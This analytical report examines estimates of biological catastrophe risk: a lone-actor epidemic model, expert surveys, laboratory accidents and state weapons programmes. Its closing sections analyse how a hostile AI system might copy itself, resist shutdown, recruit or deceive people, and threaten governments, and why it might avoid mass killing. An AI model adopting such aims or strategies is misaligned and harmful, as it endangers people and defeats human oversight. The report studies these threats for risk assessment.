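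According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people's full attention for more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it ran. METR's author proposes a large trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted. Companies would keep using the quicker tests for each release and could tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial found more uplift than expected. Tightening safeguards later would not work for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot take back copies people have already downloaded.

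## Estimates of the yearly risk

Multiplying the estimates for each factor gives a yearly risk. Righetti does this for one scenario, in which a lone actor recreates a known virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He puts the chance at about 0.15 per cent a year, or one in 670. He estimates that the chance would rise to about 1.0 per cent, or one in 100, and expected deaths from about 2,000 to about 14,000 a year, if AI systems crossed two thresholds of ability.

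No such epidemic has ever happened, so nobody can check these figures against past cases. They can only be as good as the inputs.

### The six parameters

Righetti's model splits the number of attempts and the chance of success into smaller parts:

expected deaths a year = people × laboratory success × success outside the laboratory × attempt rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

The first three parameters give the number of people able to carry out an attack. For the attempt rate, Righetti counts only people who put in at least a month of effort that year. He estimates these four parameters separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering ("science graduates"), and everybody else. He leaves out anyone who could not afford the work.

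The estimate of the number of people has the best evidence. Righetti took American graduation figures, estimated how many graduates are still of working age and have up-to-date skills, and scaled the result up to the world.

The chance of laboratory success is much more disputed. For people with doctorates, a panel of 12 experts estimated 55 to 75 per cent, answers to a larger survey implied about 11 per cent, and error rates in other technical work suggested 13 per cent. Righetti chose 20 per cent for this group and 1 per cent for science graduates. These rates are low partly because he expects most people to give up. Of those who put in one month, he assumes about a third would last three months and 8 per cent would last a year. He based this mainly on past terrorist plots and a survey, and used studies of diets, New Year's resolutions and gym membership as a rough check.

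Success outside the laboratory includes steps that a laboratory trial doesn't test, such as avoiding the police. Righetti based his lower bound for the chance of success on 32 plots since the Second World War to assassinate an American president, two of which injured or killed the target. He based his upper bound on 23 elaborate heists, 18 of which succeeded. He also reasoned that anyone who can do the laboratory work is probably more capable or more persistent than average, so he raised his estimate for novices.

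To estimate the attempt rate, he counted roughly two science graduates in 30 years who might have tried to start an epidemic if they could, or about 0.01 per million people a year. Attempts to assassinate American presidents give a rate of about 0.1 per million. The experts and forecasters he surveyed gave much higher estimates, some of which he thought unreasonable, so he relied more on the comparisons.

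He gives a successful attempt a 20 per cent chance of leading to an epidemic. The average epidemic in the model kills 2.5 million people, a figure he took from natural epidemics.

### What the AI thresholds change

The first threshold is met if, in a randomised trial, AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science graduates who can complete an entire laboratory project of this kind within three months. The second is met if, in a trial, AI helps science graduates write plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. The 153-person trial did not find the gain the first threshold requires.

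Righetti assumes that if AI crossed both thresholds, the laboratory success rate would rise from 1 to 11 per cent for science graduates, from 20 to 40 per cent for people with doctorates, and from 0.1 to 1 per cent for everyone else. He also doubles the attempt rate for both groups of novices, because more people may try something that looks easier. He keeps the success rate outside the laboratory the same, assuming that the newly able people's lower average talent would cancel out AI's help with planning.

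The table multiplies his central values. An attempt counts as successful here if the person completes both the laboratory work and every step outside it.

| Group | People | Laboratory success | Success outside the laboratory | Able people | Attempts a year per million able people | Successful attempts expected a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorates, before | 150,000 | 20 per cent | 65 per cent | 19,500 | 0.3 | 0.0059 |
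| Science graduates, before | 20 million | 1 per cent | 26 per cent | 52,000 | 0.03 | 0.0016 |
| Everybody else, before | 200 million | 0.1 per cent | 26 per cent | 52,000 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Doctorates, after | 150,000 | 40 per cent | 65 per cent | 39,000 | 0.3 | 0.0117 |
| Science graduates, after | 20 million | 11 per cent | 26 per cent | 572,000 | 0.06 | 0.0343 |
| Everybody else, after | 200 million | 1 per cent | 26 per cent | 520,000 | 0.02 | 0.0104 |

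The last column adds up to 0.0079 before AI crosses the thresholds and 0.0564 after. Since one successful attempt in five starts an epidemic, the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.16 per cent before and 1.1 per cent after. These figures are close to Righetti's own results.

Righetti's results tables mislabel the third parameter as the share of people who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped". He defines it as a success rate and correctly uses it as one when he calculates how many people are able. A reader who relied on the label would get a different answer, about 0.18 per cent before and 2.7 per cent after. That reading would also give about 306,000 able people before and 3.1 million after, more than three times his published figures of 89,000 and 981,000.

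In another inconsistency, Righetti writes that he raised novices' success rate outside the laboratory to 50 per cent, but his tables use 26 per cent. At 50 per cent, the yearly chance would be 0.2 per cent before and 2.0 per cent after. The difference is small compared with the model's uncertainty, but it shows how much a single judgement can change the headline estimate.

### Why the average toll is higher than the headline

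The remaining small differences arise because Righetti gave each parameter a range rather than a single value. He ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. His headline figures are the medians of the results.

The median is close to the simple product for the probability, but not for deaths. Multiplying a yearly chance of 0.15 per cent by an average of 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, while Righetti reports about 2,000. The 2.5 million is a mean, which a few enormous epidemics pull upwards. If deaths follow the skewed curve he uses, the median epidemic would kill only about one million.

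"Expected deaths" normally means the mean, which can be far above the median when results are skewed. If the yearly toll is equally likely to be 200, 2,000 or 20,000, the median is 2,000 but the mean is 7,400. If Righetti's simulated tolls are skewed in the same way as his inputs, their mean is about four times the median, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year before AI crosses the thresholds and 58,000 after. The mean is the right figure for comparing the cost of a safeguard with the deaths it would prevent, so the published figures probably understate the expected harm implied by his assumptions.

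They also cover only one kind of attack by one kind of attacker. Righetti therefore suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from such AI systems. In another scenario, where AI also contributes scientific discoveries that make epidemics deadlier, the yearly chance rises only to 1.3 per cent, but the median death toll rises to about 52,000.

### Which parameter matters most

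The next table starts from the 0.16 per cent found by simple multiplication. Each row sets one parameter to the bottom and then the top of Righetti's 90 per cent range, for all three groups at once, and keeps the other parameters fixed.

| Parameter changed | Yearly chance at the low end | Yearly chance at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 0.05 per cent | 0.40 per cent |
| Laboratory success | 0.03 per cent | 0.44 per cent |
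| Success outside the laboratory | 0.09 per cent | 0.29 per cent |
| Attempt rate | 0.02 per cent | 1.8 per cent |
| Chance of an epidemic | 0.08 per cent | 0.32 per cent |

Varying the attempt rate across its range changes the probability by a factor of 100, far more than varying anything else. The number of deaths per epidemic also spans a factor of 100, from 100,000 to 10 million, so it affects the expected death toll as much as the attempt rate does, though not the probability.

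AI developers' trials measure laboratory success and planning, so even a perfect trial would remove one source of uncertainty but leave the largest. Righetti thinks the attempt rate will be harder to estimate than the other parameters, although governments may know more about it than the public does. Some experts told him that one kind of plot is more than 30 times as common in the United States as public records suggest.

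The result of the AI scenario also depends heavily on the doubling of the attempt rate. Without it, the yearly chance would rise from 0.16 to 0.68 per cent, rather than to 1.1 per cent. Nearly half of the increase therefore comes from an assumption about motives that no laboratory trial could test.

Righetti's tests show that ability and motive matter more together than separately. When he raised only the laboratory success rate of science graduates, to 10 per cent, the median toll stayed below 10,000 deaths a year. When he raised only their attempt rate, to one per million, it stayed below 33,000. When he raised both, it exceeded 100,000.

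Righetti also assumes that able people with doctorates are ten times as likely to attempt mass murder as able science graduates, because they know that the option exists and have a better chance of success. This is why, in the model, people with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the risk before AI crosses the thresholds and only a fifth after. Amodei, by contrast, suspects that highly trained people are less likely than others to want mass murder.

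If both groups had the science graduates' attempt rate, the yearly chance before AI's effect would fall to about 0.05 per cent, while the chance after it would still be about 0.9 per cent. AI would then multiply the risk by 17 instead of seven. Someone who agrees with Amodei should therefore estimate a lower risk today than Righetti does, but think AI could increase it by a larger factor.

### What the reviewers changed

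Six subject specialists and five "superforecasters" (people with very good records in forecasting contests) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The specialists included Kathleen Vogel, who has argued that threat assessments neglect tacit knowledge, and Gary Ackerman, who studies terrorists' motives. The figures in brackets are 90 per cent ranges. The reviewers' central figures and range endpoints are medians of their individual answers.

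| | Righetti | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance before | 0.15 per cent (0.02 to 1.4) | 0.1 per cent (0.01 to 1) |
| Yearly chance after | 1.0 per cent (0.15 to 13) | 0.6 per cent (0.1 to 3.3) |
| Deaths a year before | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) |
| Deaths a year after | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The reviewers disagreed a lot despite the similar medians. On several parameters, some reviewers' 90 per cent ranges did not overlap, so at least one person in each such pair was nearly certain of something the other thought very unlikely. The reviewers also read a draft of Righetti's reasoning and worked with his model before answering, which probably drew their estimates towards his. He acknowledges this, and chose specialists with differing published views partly to get a range of opinion.

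Their estimates also became less precise as the questions involved more real-world factors. The middle of the group's ranges spanned about a factor of 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic, and 1,000 for deaths.

### Two surveys of experts and forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran two surveys that asked larger groups to judge the overall chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, without multiplying six parameters. Such outbreaks include laboratory accidents and releases by states, so the answers cover more than the risk from lone actors.

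The first survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025. The respondents were 46 experts in biology or biosecurity, nearly four-fifths of them with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how that chance would change if AI reached each of 13 levels of ability or if governments and companies added safeguards.

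The second survey accompanied the 153-person laboratory trial. Parry and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the respondents knew the trial's result, and questioned 65 of the 77 again about three months later, after they had learned it. In this survey, outbreaks that did at least $1 trillion in damage also counted.

| Survey | Condition | Median chance in 2028 |
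|---|---|---|
| First, experts only | None | 0.3 per cent |
| First, experts only | AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5 per cent |
| First, experts only | AI enables half of non-experts to recreate a virus | 1.25 per cent |
| First, experts only | The same, with safeguards by AI companies and mandatory screening by suppliers | 0.4 per cent |
| Second | None, before the trial result | 0.3 per cent |
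| Second | None, after the trial result | 0.2 per cent |
| Second | A later trial finds 25 per cent success with AI and 5 per cent without | 0.7 per cent |
| Second | A later trial finds 50 per cent success | 1.3 per cent |

Both groups put the risk at about 1.3 per cent if half of all novices could succeed. This agreement is encouraging because the questions and most of the circumstances were different, but it does not show that either group is right.

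Individual estimates also varied widely around the medians. Before the trial result, a quarter of the people in the second survey put the chance at 0.005 per cent or less, and a quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, so even the middle half of the group disagreed by a factor of up to 200.

The forecasters underestimated how fast AI would learn to answer virology questions and overestimated how much this would help novices in the laboratory. In the first survey, most thought that AI would not match the top virologists on the written test until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. In the second survey, the median forecast was that 27 per cent of novices with AI and 12 per cent of those without it would complete the core laboratory tasks. In fact, about 5 per cent of those with AI and 7 per cent of those without it did.

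The 1.5 per cent figure is hard to interpret. The experts in the first survey said that the risk would be five times as high if AI passed the virology test, and AI had already passed it. Yet the people in the second survey, who answered months later, still started from 0.3 per cent. They were a different group, and some may not have known about the test. But the most likely explanation is that people are more alarmed when they imagine AI passing a test than when it has passed and they have seen little come of it. If so, other estimates based on hypothetical AI abilities may also be too high.

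After learning the trial result, 26 people lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, although novices with AI had done only about a fifth as well as forecast. A small change is reasonable, because the trial did not measure the risk from accidents or states. If novices with AI had accounted for a fifth of the original risk, eliminating their share would have lowered it only from 0.3 to 0.24 per cent.

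For the same reason, the respondents thought that a fivefold increase in laboratory success would only about double the risk. Righetti's estimate rises sevenfold because it leaves out accidents and states, and because he also assumes that more people would try. But his figures do not fit well with the surveys' starting point. Nearly all the epidemics in his model kill more than 100,000 people, so a yearly chance of 0.15 per cent would make lone actors responsible for about half of the human-caused risk that the experts estimated. The two estimates are also not fully independent, since Righetti used answers from the first survey to choose several of his parameters.

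Superforecasters predicted the trial best, with median forecasts of 16 per cent for novices with AI and 8 per cent for those without. Virologists did worst, at 40 and 30 per cent. Perhaps they forget how hard the work was to learn because they do it every day. But the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and the trial was a single event.

Still, the 15 people with the most accurate forecasts also gave a lower outbreak risk, at 0.18 per cent before the result and 0.10 per cent after. Similarly, in a large forecasting tournament held in 2022, superforecasters generally expected less catastrophic risk from biology than specialists did, except for natural disease, where the superforecasters' median was slightly higher, according to Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* Correctly forecasting a laboratory trial is some evidence of good judgement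 about laboratories, but little evidence of good judgement about how many people want to start an epidemic.

The median respondent expected 7 per cent of novices with AI to finish if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent if it were repeated in 2030. These forecasts deserve little confidence because the group badly misjudged the first trial and the virology test.

### Why other researchers leave the numbers out

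In their July 2026 paper, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula, which multiplies the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm from each success, but they do not estimate the risk for biology. They describe the chance of success as a chain of stages and assign no value to the number of attempts or the harm from each success. They conclude that the evidence is too limited to produce a number that a regulator could defend, and they use the formula to show which evidence is missing.

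They do give numbers for computer crime, where there is a baseline. They put worldwide losses without AI at about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion) and estimate that advanced models available to the public could add about $68 billion. Nearly three-quarters of the increase comes from common crimes such as phishing and ordinary malicious software. The $68 billion estimate assumes that AI doesn't help defenders. If defenders used AI to prevent three-quarters of the extra common crime, the increase would fall to about $31 billion.

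Even these figures are partly invented. Anterola and colleagues chose the losses for each type of crime to add up to $500 billion, and they describe many of their other inputs as illustrative. The figures also don't measure deaths, so they have little bearing on mass-casualty events.

For catastrophic terrorism, Kempkey and colleagues judge whether AI is likely to raise the attempt rate, the success rate or the severity, but not by how much. They think AI help with planning will probably raise the attempt and success rates, and that a rise in severity is a realistic possibility. This approach avoids false precision, but readers can't tell from it whether the risk would grow by 10% or tenfold.

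Part of the disagreement is about purpose. Anterola and colleagues want a threshold that outsiders can audit and that a regulator could one day enforce against a company. A company could easily contest a limit based on Righetti's attempt rate. Righetti wants to help people who must decide before good evidence exists, and a wide range may serve them better than no estimate.

### Are the figures just guesses?

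Critics of these estimates can point out that the most important inputs are opinions. Multiplying six opinions together does not produce a measurement, and "0.15 per cent" suggests far more precision than the reasoning behind it supports. It would also take a long time to check the figure against experience. Even if Righetti's higher estimate of 1.05 per cent a year were right, there would be a 90 per cent chance of no such epidemic in ten years.

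People using similar methods can also reach opposite conclusions. Righetti gives the example of Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, who both modelled the risk of nuclear terrorism but disagreed sharply about its size.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports technical doubts from a workshop with 22 experts. Researchers have not agreed on how to build risk models, and most models treat their parameters as independent, which is rarely justified. The number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from ten pairs with five parameters to 45 with ten.

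Ignoring the links between parameters can make the estimated risk too low. Suppose the chance of laboratory success is equally likely to be 1 per cent with an attempt rate of 0.03 per million, or 11 per cent with an attempt rate of 0.06 per million. Multiplying the averages, 6 per cent and 0.045 per million, understates the risk by more than a fifth, because the high values occur together. Righetti allows for some links by adjusting his parameters by hand, which keeps the model easy to follow but makes it depend more on his judgement.

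Jackson and colleagues also expect it to become even harder to estimate what AI adds. Researchers need to know what attackers could do without AI, and this will be harder to observe as ordinary work comes to include it.

Defenders of the estimates reply that decisions about safeguards depend on the size of the risk whether or not anyone estimates it. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would halve the risk in Righetti's scenario. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency values preventing one death at about $8.75 million, so the safeguard would have to prevent about 114 deaths a year to be worth its cost. With an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, it would do so if the yearly chance of an epidemic was above about 0.009 per cent, or one in 11,000. An official who rejects the safeguard as too expensive is acting as if the chance is lower than that.

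In this case a very rough estimate is good enough, because Righetti's whole 90 per cent range, even without the AI thresholds, is above 0.009 per cent. But if the safeguard cost $100 billion a year, the yearly chance would have to be above about 0.9 per cent, which is close to the middle of his range for the AI scenario. The answer would then depend on the guesses that critics distrust, so such estimates can support cheap precautions much better than expensive ones.

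The argument that decisions imply numbers also has limits. An official might reject the safeguard because it would not work or would invade people's privacy, and neither reason implies a low estimate of the risk. Some decisions need only a ranking of options. Reading a figure such as "0.15 per cent" may also make an official forget that the risk is unknown.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) defends using such forecasts without claiming that they are right. It relies on the 2022 tournament, whose 170 participants had reasons to be careful and had to discuss their answers with each other. It calls the results "probably the best that currently exist in the world". That is a reasonable case for using them, but even the best available forecast of a rare event can be poor.

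A model like Righetti's may be most useful for showing where people disagree. Someone who thinks a yearly chance of 0.15 per cent is absurd has to say which parameter is wrong, and can try another value to see whether it matters. The chance falls to 0.016 per cent if laboratory work is ten times as hard as Righetti thinks, and rises to 1.6 per cent if the attempt rate is ten times as high.

People can also focus on a risk because someone has estimated it. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Al Mauroni quotes the biosecurity specialists Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who complain that the field is "overly focused" on the lone terrorist with a virus and neglects states and organised groups. Righetti chose that scenario partly because AI could help lone actors more than abler groups. That is a good reason to study what AI might add, but it does not make lone actors the largest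 source of biological risk.

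## Comparison with accidents, states and AI systems acting on their own

Besides lone actors, mass casualties could come from laboratory accidents, state weapons programmes or, one day, an AI system pursuing aims that nobody gave it. Anyone deciding what to prevent first needs to know how these dangers compare, and how far evidence about lone actors applies to the others.

### Misuse, accident and structure

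People who study AI risk often sort it into misuse, where a person uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where an AI system does harm that nobody intended. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) adds structural risk, which arises when a technology changes people's circumstances or incentives in ways that make harm more likely. This can happen even if nobody misuses the technology and it works as designed. The paper's example is the European railway system before the First World War. Because the timetables interlocked, countries had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and some historians think this contributed to the outbreak and scale of the war.

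AI could have a similar effect if it helped one country find another's hidden nuclear missiles. The second country might then strike first in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

The three causes call for different remedies. Preventing misuse means changing what malicious people want or what they can get, while preventing accidents takes more careful or more skilled engineers. Reducing structural risks requires rules that bind everybody, because anyone who replaced one person would face the same pressure.

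Many events have more than one of these causes. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision software. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. The crash was an accident because nobody intended it, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe also count it as structural because competition pushed the engineers to take the risk.

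A lone actor's attack is misuse, but it could also have a structural cause, for instance if competition led a company to release a model before it had finished testing the safeguards.

Negligence is harder to classify. A commenter on the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* places negligent but unintended harm between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. The word "accident" is also confusing because some writers, including the Center on Long-Term Risk, use it for a takeover by an AI system with its own aims. This report counts such a takeover as loss of control, separate from accidents.

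A more recent scheme describes each risk by several properties instead of giving it one label. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six risks, including weapons of mass destruction, computer attacks, and sudden and gradual loss of control, along seven dimensions. Three of these are whether anybody intends the harm, whether humans, AI systems or both cause it, and whether the AI does harm by succeeding at something or by failing. Misuse of AI for weapons is intentional, is caused by humans, and depends on the AI being good at its task.

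This scheme handles mixed cases better, though some of its entries are doubtful. For example, Chin classifies the harm from such weapons as mostly limited to the people directly involved, but most victims of an attack have no part in it.

Overlapping categories are also a problem when people add up risks, because some catastrophes get counted twice. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 specialists, asked separately about "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", but according to its notes, an AI system helping somebody make a biological weapon could belong to both. Assuming no new safeguards, the specialists put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.0 per cent for the first category and 21.5 per cent for the second.

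### Laboratory accidents

A laboratory accident can happen without malice, and the people involved already have the skill and materials that a lone novice lacks. The best-known attempt to estimate this risk followed a dispute over gain-of-function research, here meaning experiments that may make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some of this work. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* reports that the National Institutes of Health then paid Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, $1.1 million to assess the risks and benefits.

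Gryphon Scientific modelled an accident in three stages: an infection outside the laboratory's containment, an outbreak that escapes local control, and a global pandemic. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, stressed that the study was comparative, measuring how much the risk changes when scientists work with modified viruses instead of natural ones. A comparison with lone actors requires an estimate of how often an accident would start a pandemic, which is harder to produce.

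Gryphon did offer such a figure, with strong caveats. It knew of no laboratory worker catching the virus they were studying in 100 relevant laboratories over 20 years, so it assumed that three such infections had gone unreported, which is 0.15 a year. In its model, each infection had about a 0.4 per cent chance of leading to a pandemic. Multiplying the two gives 0.06 per cent a year, or one pandemic in about 1,700 years. Gryphon's published range was one in 750 to 5,000 years.

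Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, thinks this is probably far too low. He doubts that there were no infections, since a worker with a mild illness might not notice it or might assume it came from outside the laboratory. He also objects to the 0.4 per cent, which Gryphon got by multiplying a 2 per cent chance that an infection causes a local outbreak by a 20 per cent chance that the outbreak becomes a pandemic. Klotz argues that a single infected researcher could start a pandemic directly, so the first step is unnecessary and the true figure is likely 50 times higher.

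A pandemic has to begin with somebody infecting the people nearby, so the local stage exists. The disagreement is about whether its probability is 2 per cent or much higher. If Klotz's correction and Gryphon's figure of three infections are both right, such research would start a pandemic about once every 33 years. At that rate, there would still be a 54 per cent chance of 20 years without one, so the lack of a known case hardly counts against Klotz.

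The lack of known infections is better evidence, because it covers 2,000 laboratory-years (100 laboratories over 20 years). Dividing three by the number of laboratory-years gives an approximate 95 per cent upper bound of three infections per 2,000 laboratory-years, the same rate that Gryphon assumed. That assumption is therefore pessimistic if the record is complete, but it could be too optimistic if the record is full of gaps, as Klotz believes.

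Klotz also complains that figures such as "once every 5,000 years" sound safe because they leave out the consequences. In his example, ten high-security laboratories working for ten years together have a one in 56,000 chance of starting a pandemic. He assumes that the pandemic would kill about 90 million people, so the average toll is 16 deaths per laboratory per year. He points out that no ethics board would approve a study expected to kill 16 people a year.

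Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, give Gryphon's range for accidents in the United States as 0.002 to 0.1 per cent a year. Gryphon judged deliberate misuse of the same research to be about as serious as accidents, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie double the range. They then multiply it by four because they assume that three-quarters of the research happens in other countries. This gives 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year for the whole world, half of it from accidents.

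That leaves 0.008 to 0.4 per cent for accidents. We can't tell from these figures whether accidents or lone actors are the greater danger, because this range overlaps heavily with Righetti's for lone actors and the two measure different things. The accident estimate covers global pandemics from a single kind of research, while Righetti's covers epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths.

Accidents should be easier to estimate than attacks. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, explain that an accident has to follow a fairly predictable series of events, and that some records of laboratory failures exist. To estimate the risk of an attack, an analyst also has to guess what somebody wants and is able to do. Even for accidents, one disputed step changes the estimate 50-fold. More recent work has not removed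 this difficulty. Tieman, Oliboni and Campos (2025), in *Assessing Global Pandemic Risks from Emerging Infectious Diseases*, model how laboratory leaks and natural outbreaks would spread through air travel, but they use relative measures of risk, which can help identify the most dangerous countries but don't show how often to expect a leak.

AI could raise the risk of accidents as well as attacks. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* gives the argument that AI will speed up the discovery of powerful technologies, and that more powerful technologies mean worse accidents. It also gives the counterargument that AI that does general scientific work should speed up protective measures too.

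### States

States have already caused the mass casualties that people fear from lone actors. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 cases from 1915 to 2000 in which a state used, or may have used, biological weapons. In the deadliest, a Japanese attack in China caused an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people, while no lone actor is known to have killed thousands.

Eighteen cases in 85 years is about one every five years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie halve this rate for the future because many of the cases happened during wars between great powers. Most also came before the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, and involved countries that have since given up their programmes. Even the halved rate of 10 per cent a year may be too high today.

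States also have more to lose than a lone actor, because others can attack their territory and a disease they release could infect their own citizens. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, considers large-scale biological attacks by states unlikely in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise, although the US State Department is concerned about the capabilities of Russia, China, North Korea and Iran.

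A weapons programme can also kill people by accident. In 1979, a release from a Soviet military facility killed at least 66 people. That event belongs under both states and accidents, because the programme had a superpower's resources but nobody intended the release.

### Amateurs, insiders or governments

Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson compared biohackers, disgruntled postdocs and bad governments in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020). They treat a biological catastrophe as a chain of independent steps. More powerful actors have a better chance at each step, but they are much rarer than weak ones. Which group poses the greater risk depends on whether the large number of weak actors makes up for their poor chances.

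In an invented example, a million amateurs each have a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at each step, 10,000 insiders have a 50 per cent chance, and ten governments have a 90 per cent chance. The table shows how many would be expected to succeed if everyone tried once.

| Steps in the chain | Amateurs | Insiders | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 8.1 |
| 6 | 1 | 156 | 5.3 |
| 12 | 0.000001 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

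With two steps, amateurs account for most of the successes. With six, insiders do, and with twelve, the ten governments have more successes than everyone else.

Sandberg and Nelson reach a similar result. If a catastrophe happened, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, but weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls. If one step is much harder than the others, it limits everyone. AI would therefore shift the danger towards amateurs if it did whole steps for them, but much less if it didn't help with the hardest step. The table covers only ability, and the ranking could also change if one group were much more willing to try.

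In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) argues that one stage of development is so much harder than the rest that only a well-resourced group deliberately trying to do harm could cause a global biological catastrophe. This would rule out both poorly resourced attackers and accidents. He wants governments to concentrate on detecting large secret programmes and to worry less about controlling what millions of people can obtain.

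Montague presents this as a correction of Sandberg and Nelson, who he says saw graduate students and amateurs as most of the danger. But in their own summary, they name powerful actors as the likelier culprits unless the chain is short, so the two papers are closer than he suggests. Montague acknowledges that there are no empirical data on the question, so his argument is theoretical. It also concerns only the very worst catastrophes, which are far larger than an outbreak that killed 100,000 people.

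### From a lone person to a hostile AI system

The dispute about lone actors also bears on loss of control, where an AI system pursues its own aims and people can no longer correct or stop it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes both dangers. In one, AI helps bad actors make weapons, and in the other, a rogue system copies itself and resists shutdown. If one person with little money and no organisation could cause mass death, then it doesn't require wealth, an army or a government, and an AI system without them might be able to cause it too.

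The next step in the argument is that a hostile AI system able to kill millions of people could use that ability to threaten governments or weaken those who might shut it down. Mass killing that required few resources would therefore make it easier for an AI system to take power. If this is right, evidence that lone actors are becoming more dangerous is also evidence that loss of control of AI is becoming more dangerous.

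The weak point in the argument is the assumption that an AI system with network access can do whatever a person can. This is plausible for the informational route, where a person also works through a computer, but much less plausible for the physical route, because the lone person and the people whose work that person relies on have bodies.

An AI system would also lack the legal standing to own property or sign a contract in its own name, so it would have to act through a person or company, and somebody might ask who was behind the request. It would have no relatives, old friends or anyone else whose trust in it began before the current conversation. A human conspirator can sometimes rely on such people to stay quiet.

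An AI system acting on its own may have the knowledge a novice lacks, but it cannot do the physical work. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices with advice from AI systems mostly failed. An AI system that recruited a similar novice would face the same difficulty, and would first have to persuade or deceive the recruit. Recruiting an expert would help it more, but there are few experts, and they are better able to recognise what they are being asked to do.

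If an AI system did find a willing human partner, misuse would be hard to distinguish from loss of control, because the human and the AI would be using each other. Axios mentions the possibility of a rogue system developing weapons for "nefarious actors". A safeguard designed only for misuse or only for loss of control might not work against the combination.

### Speed, copies and skill

An AI system could also have advantages over any lone person. It can work without sleep and, on many tasks, much faster than people. It may have expert knowledge of several fields, whereas a human attacker usually has one speciality at most. It can also copy itself, so it could divide the work among thousands of copies without recruiting anyone. Past weapons programmes suffered from rivalry, secrecy and poor communication between specialists, and copies with the same aim might suffer less from all three.

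The number of hostile AI systems also depends on whether copies of a model share the same aims. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a model has hostile aims, and a company runs a million copies of it. If each copy's aims were independent, about 10,000 copies would be hostile. But if all the copies share the same aims, there is a 99 per cent chance that none is hostile and a 1 per cent chance that all of them are.

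Human attackers are more independent of one another than AI systems are. Some people almost certainly want to kill without limit, but they are scattered and few of them cooperate. It is uncertain whether any AI system will have such an aim, but if one does, very many copies may have it at once, although copies may differ somewhat because they receive different instructions and see different information. A long period without a hostile AI system would therefore be less reassuring than a similar period without a lone attacker, because a single new model could introduce many hostile systems at once.

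Speed and the ability to run many copies help an AI system with planning, computer attacks and persuasion, but do little to hasten physical work that has to wait for materials, machines or living things. Computer-controlled machines that do physical work would partly make up for its lack of a body, so an AI system could become more dangerous without becoming more intelligent.

### Why a hostile AI system might avoid mass death

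Some lone actors want people to die. An AI system with aims of its own would more probably treat mass death as a means to something else. It would often be a bad means, because the system depends on people to make its chips, maintain its buildings and supply its electricity. If an epidemic killed the technicians or kept them at home, the system could stop working within weeks. Like a terrorist group with supporters to protect, it would therefore have a reason to avoid mass killing.

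A catastrophic attack might also lead governments that had ignored a misbehaving AI system to shut down data centres, so a system that aimed to keep running would have reason to avoid attracting attention.

This is a reason to expect restraint from a system that plans well and depends on people, but neither condition is certain. A system might misjudge the consequences or care more about a short-term goal than its own survival. It might also need only to threaten mass death, and a credible threat requires the ability to carry it out. A system would also depend less on people if robots took over running power stations and making chips.

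The ability to destroy also does not give an actor the ability to rule. Some nuclear-armed states could kill many millions of people, but none controls the world. Other countries can retaliate, and a ruined city is of little use to the attacker. If everyone could cause mass destruction with few resources, a hostile AI system would be one of many actors able to threaten the rest. Its immunity to disease would give it an advantage over human rivals only once it no longer needed people to keep it running.

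### Takeover without cheap destruction

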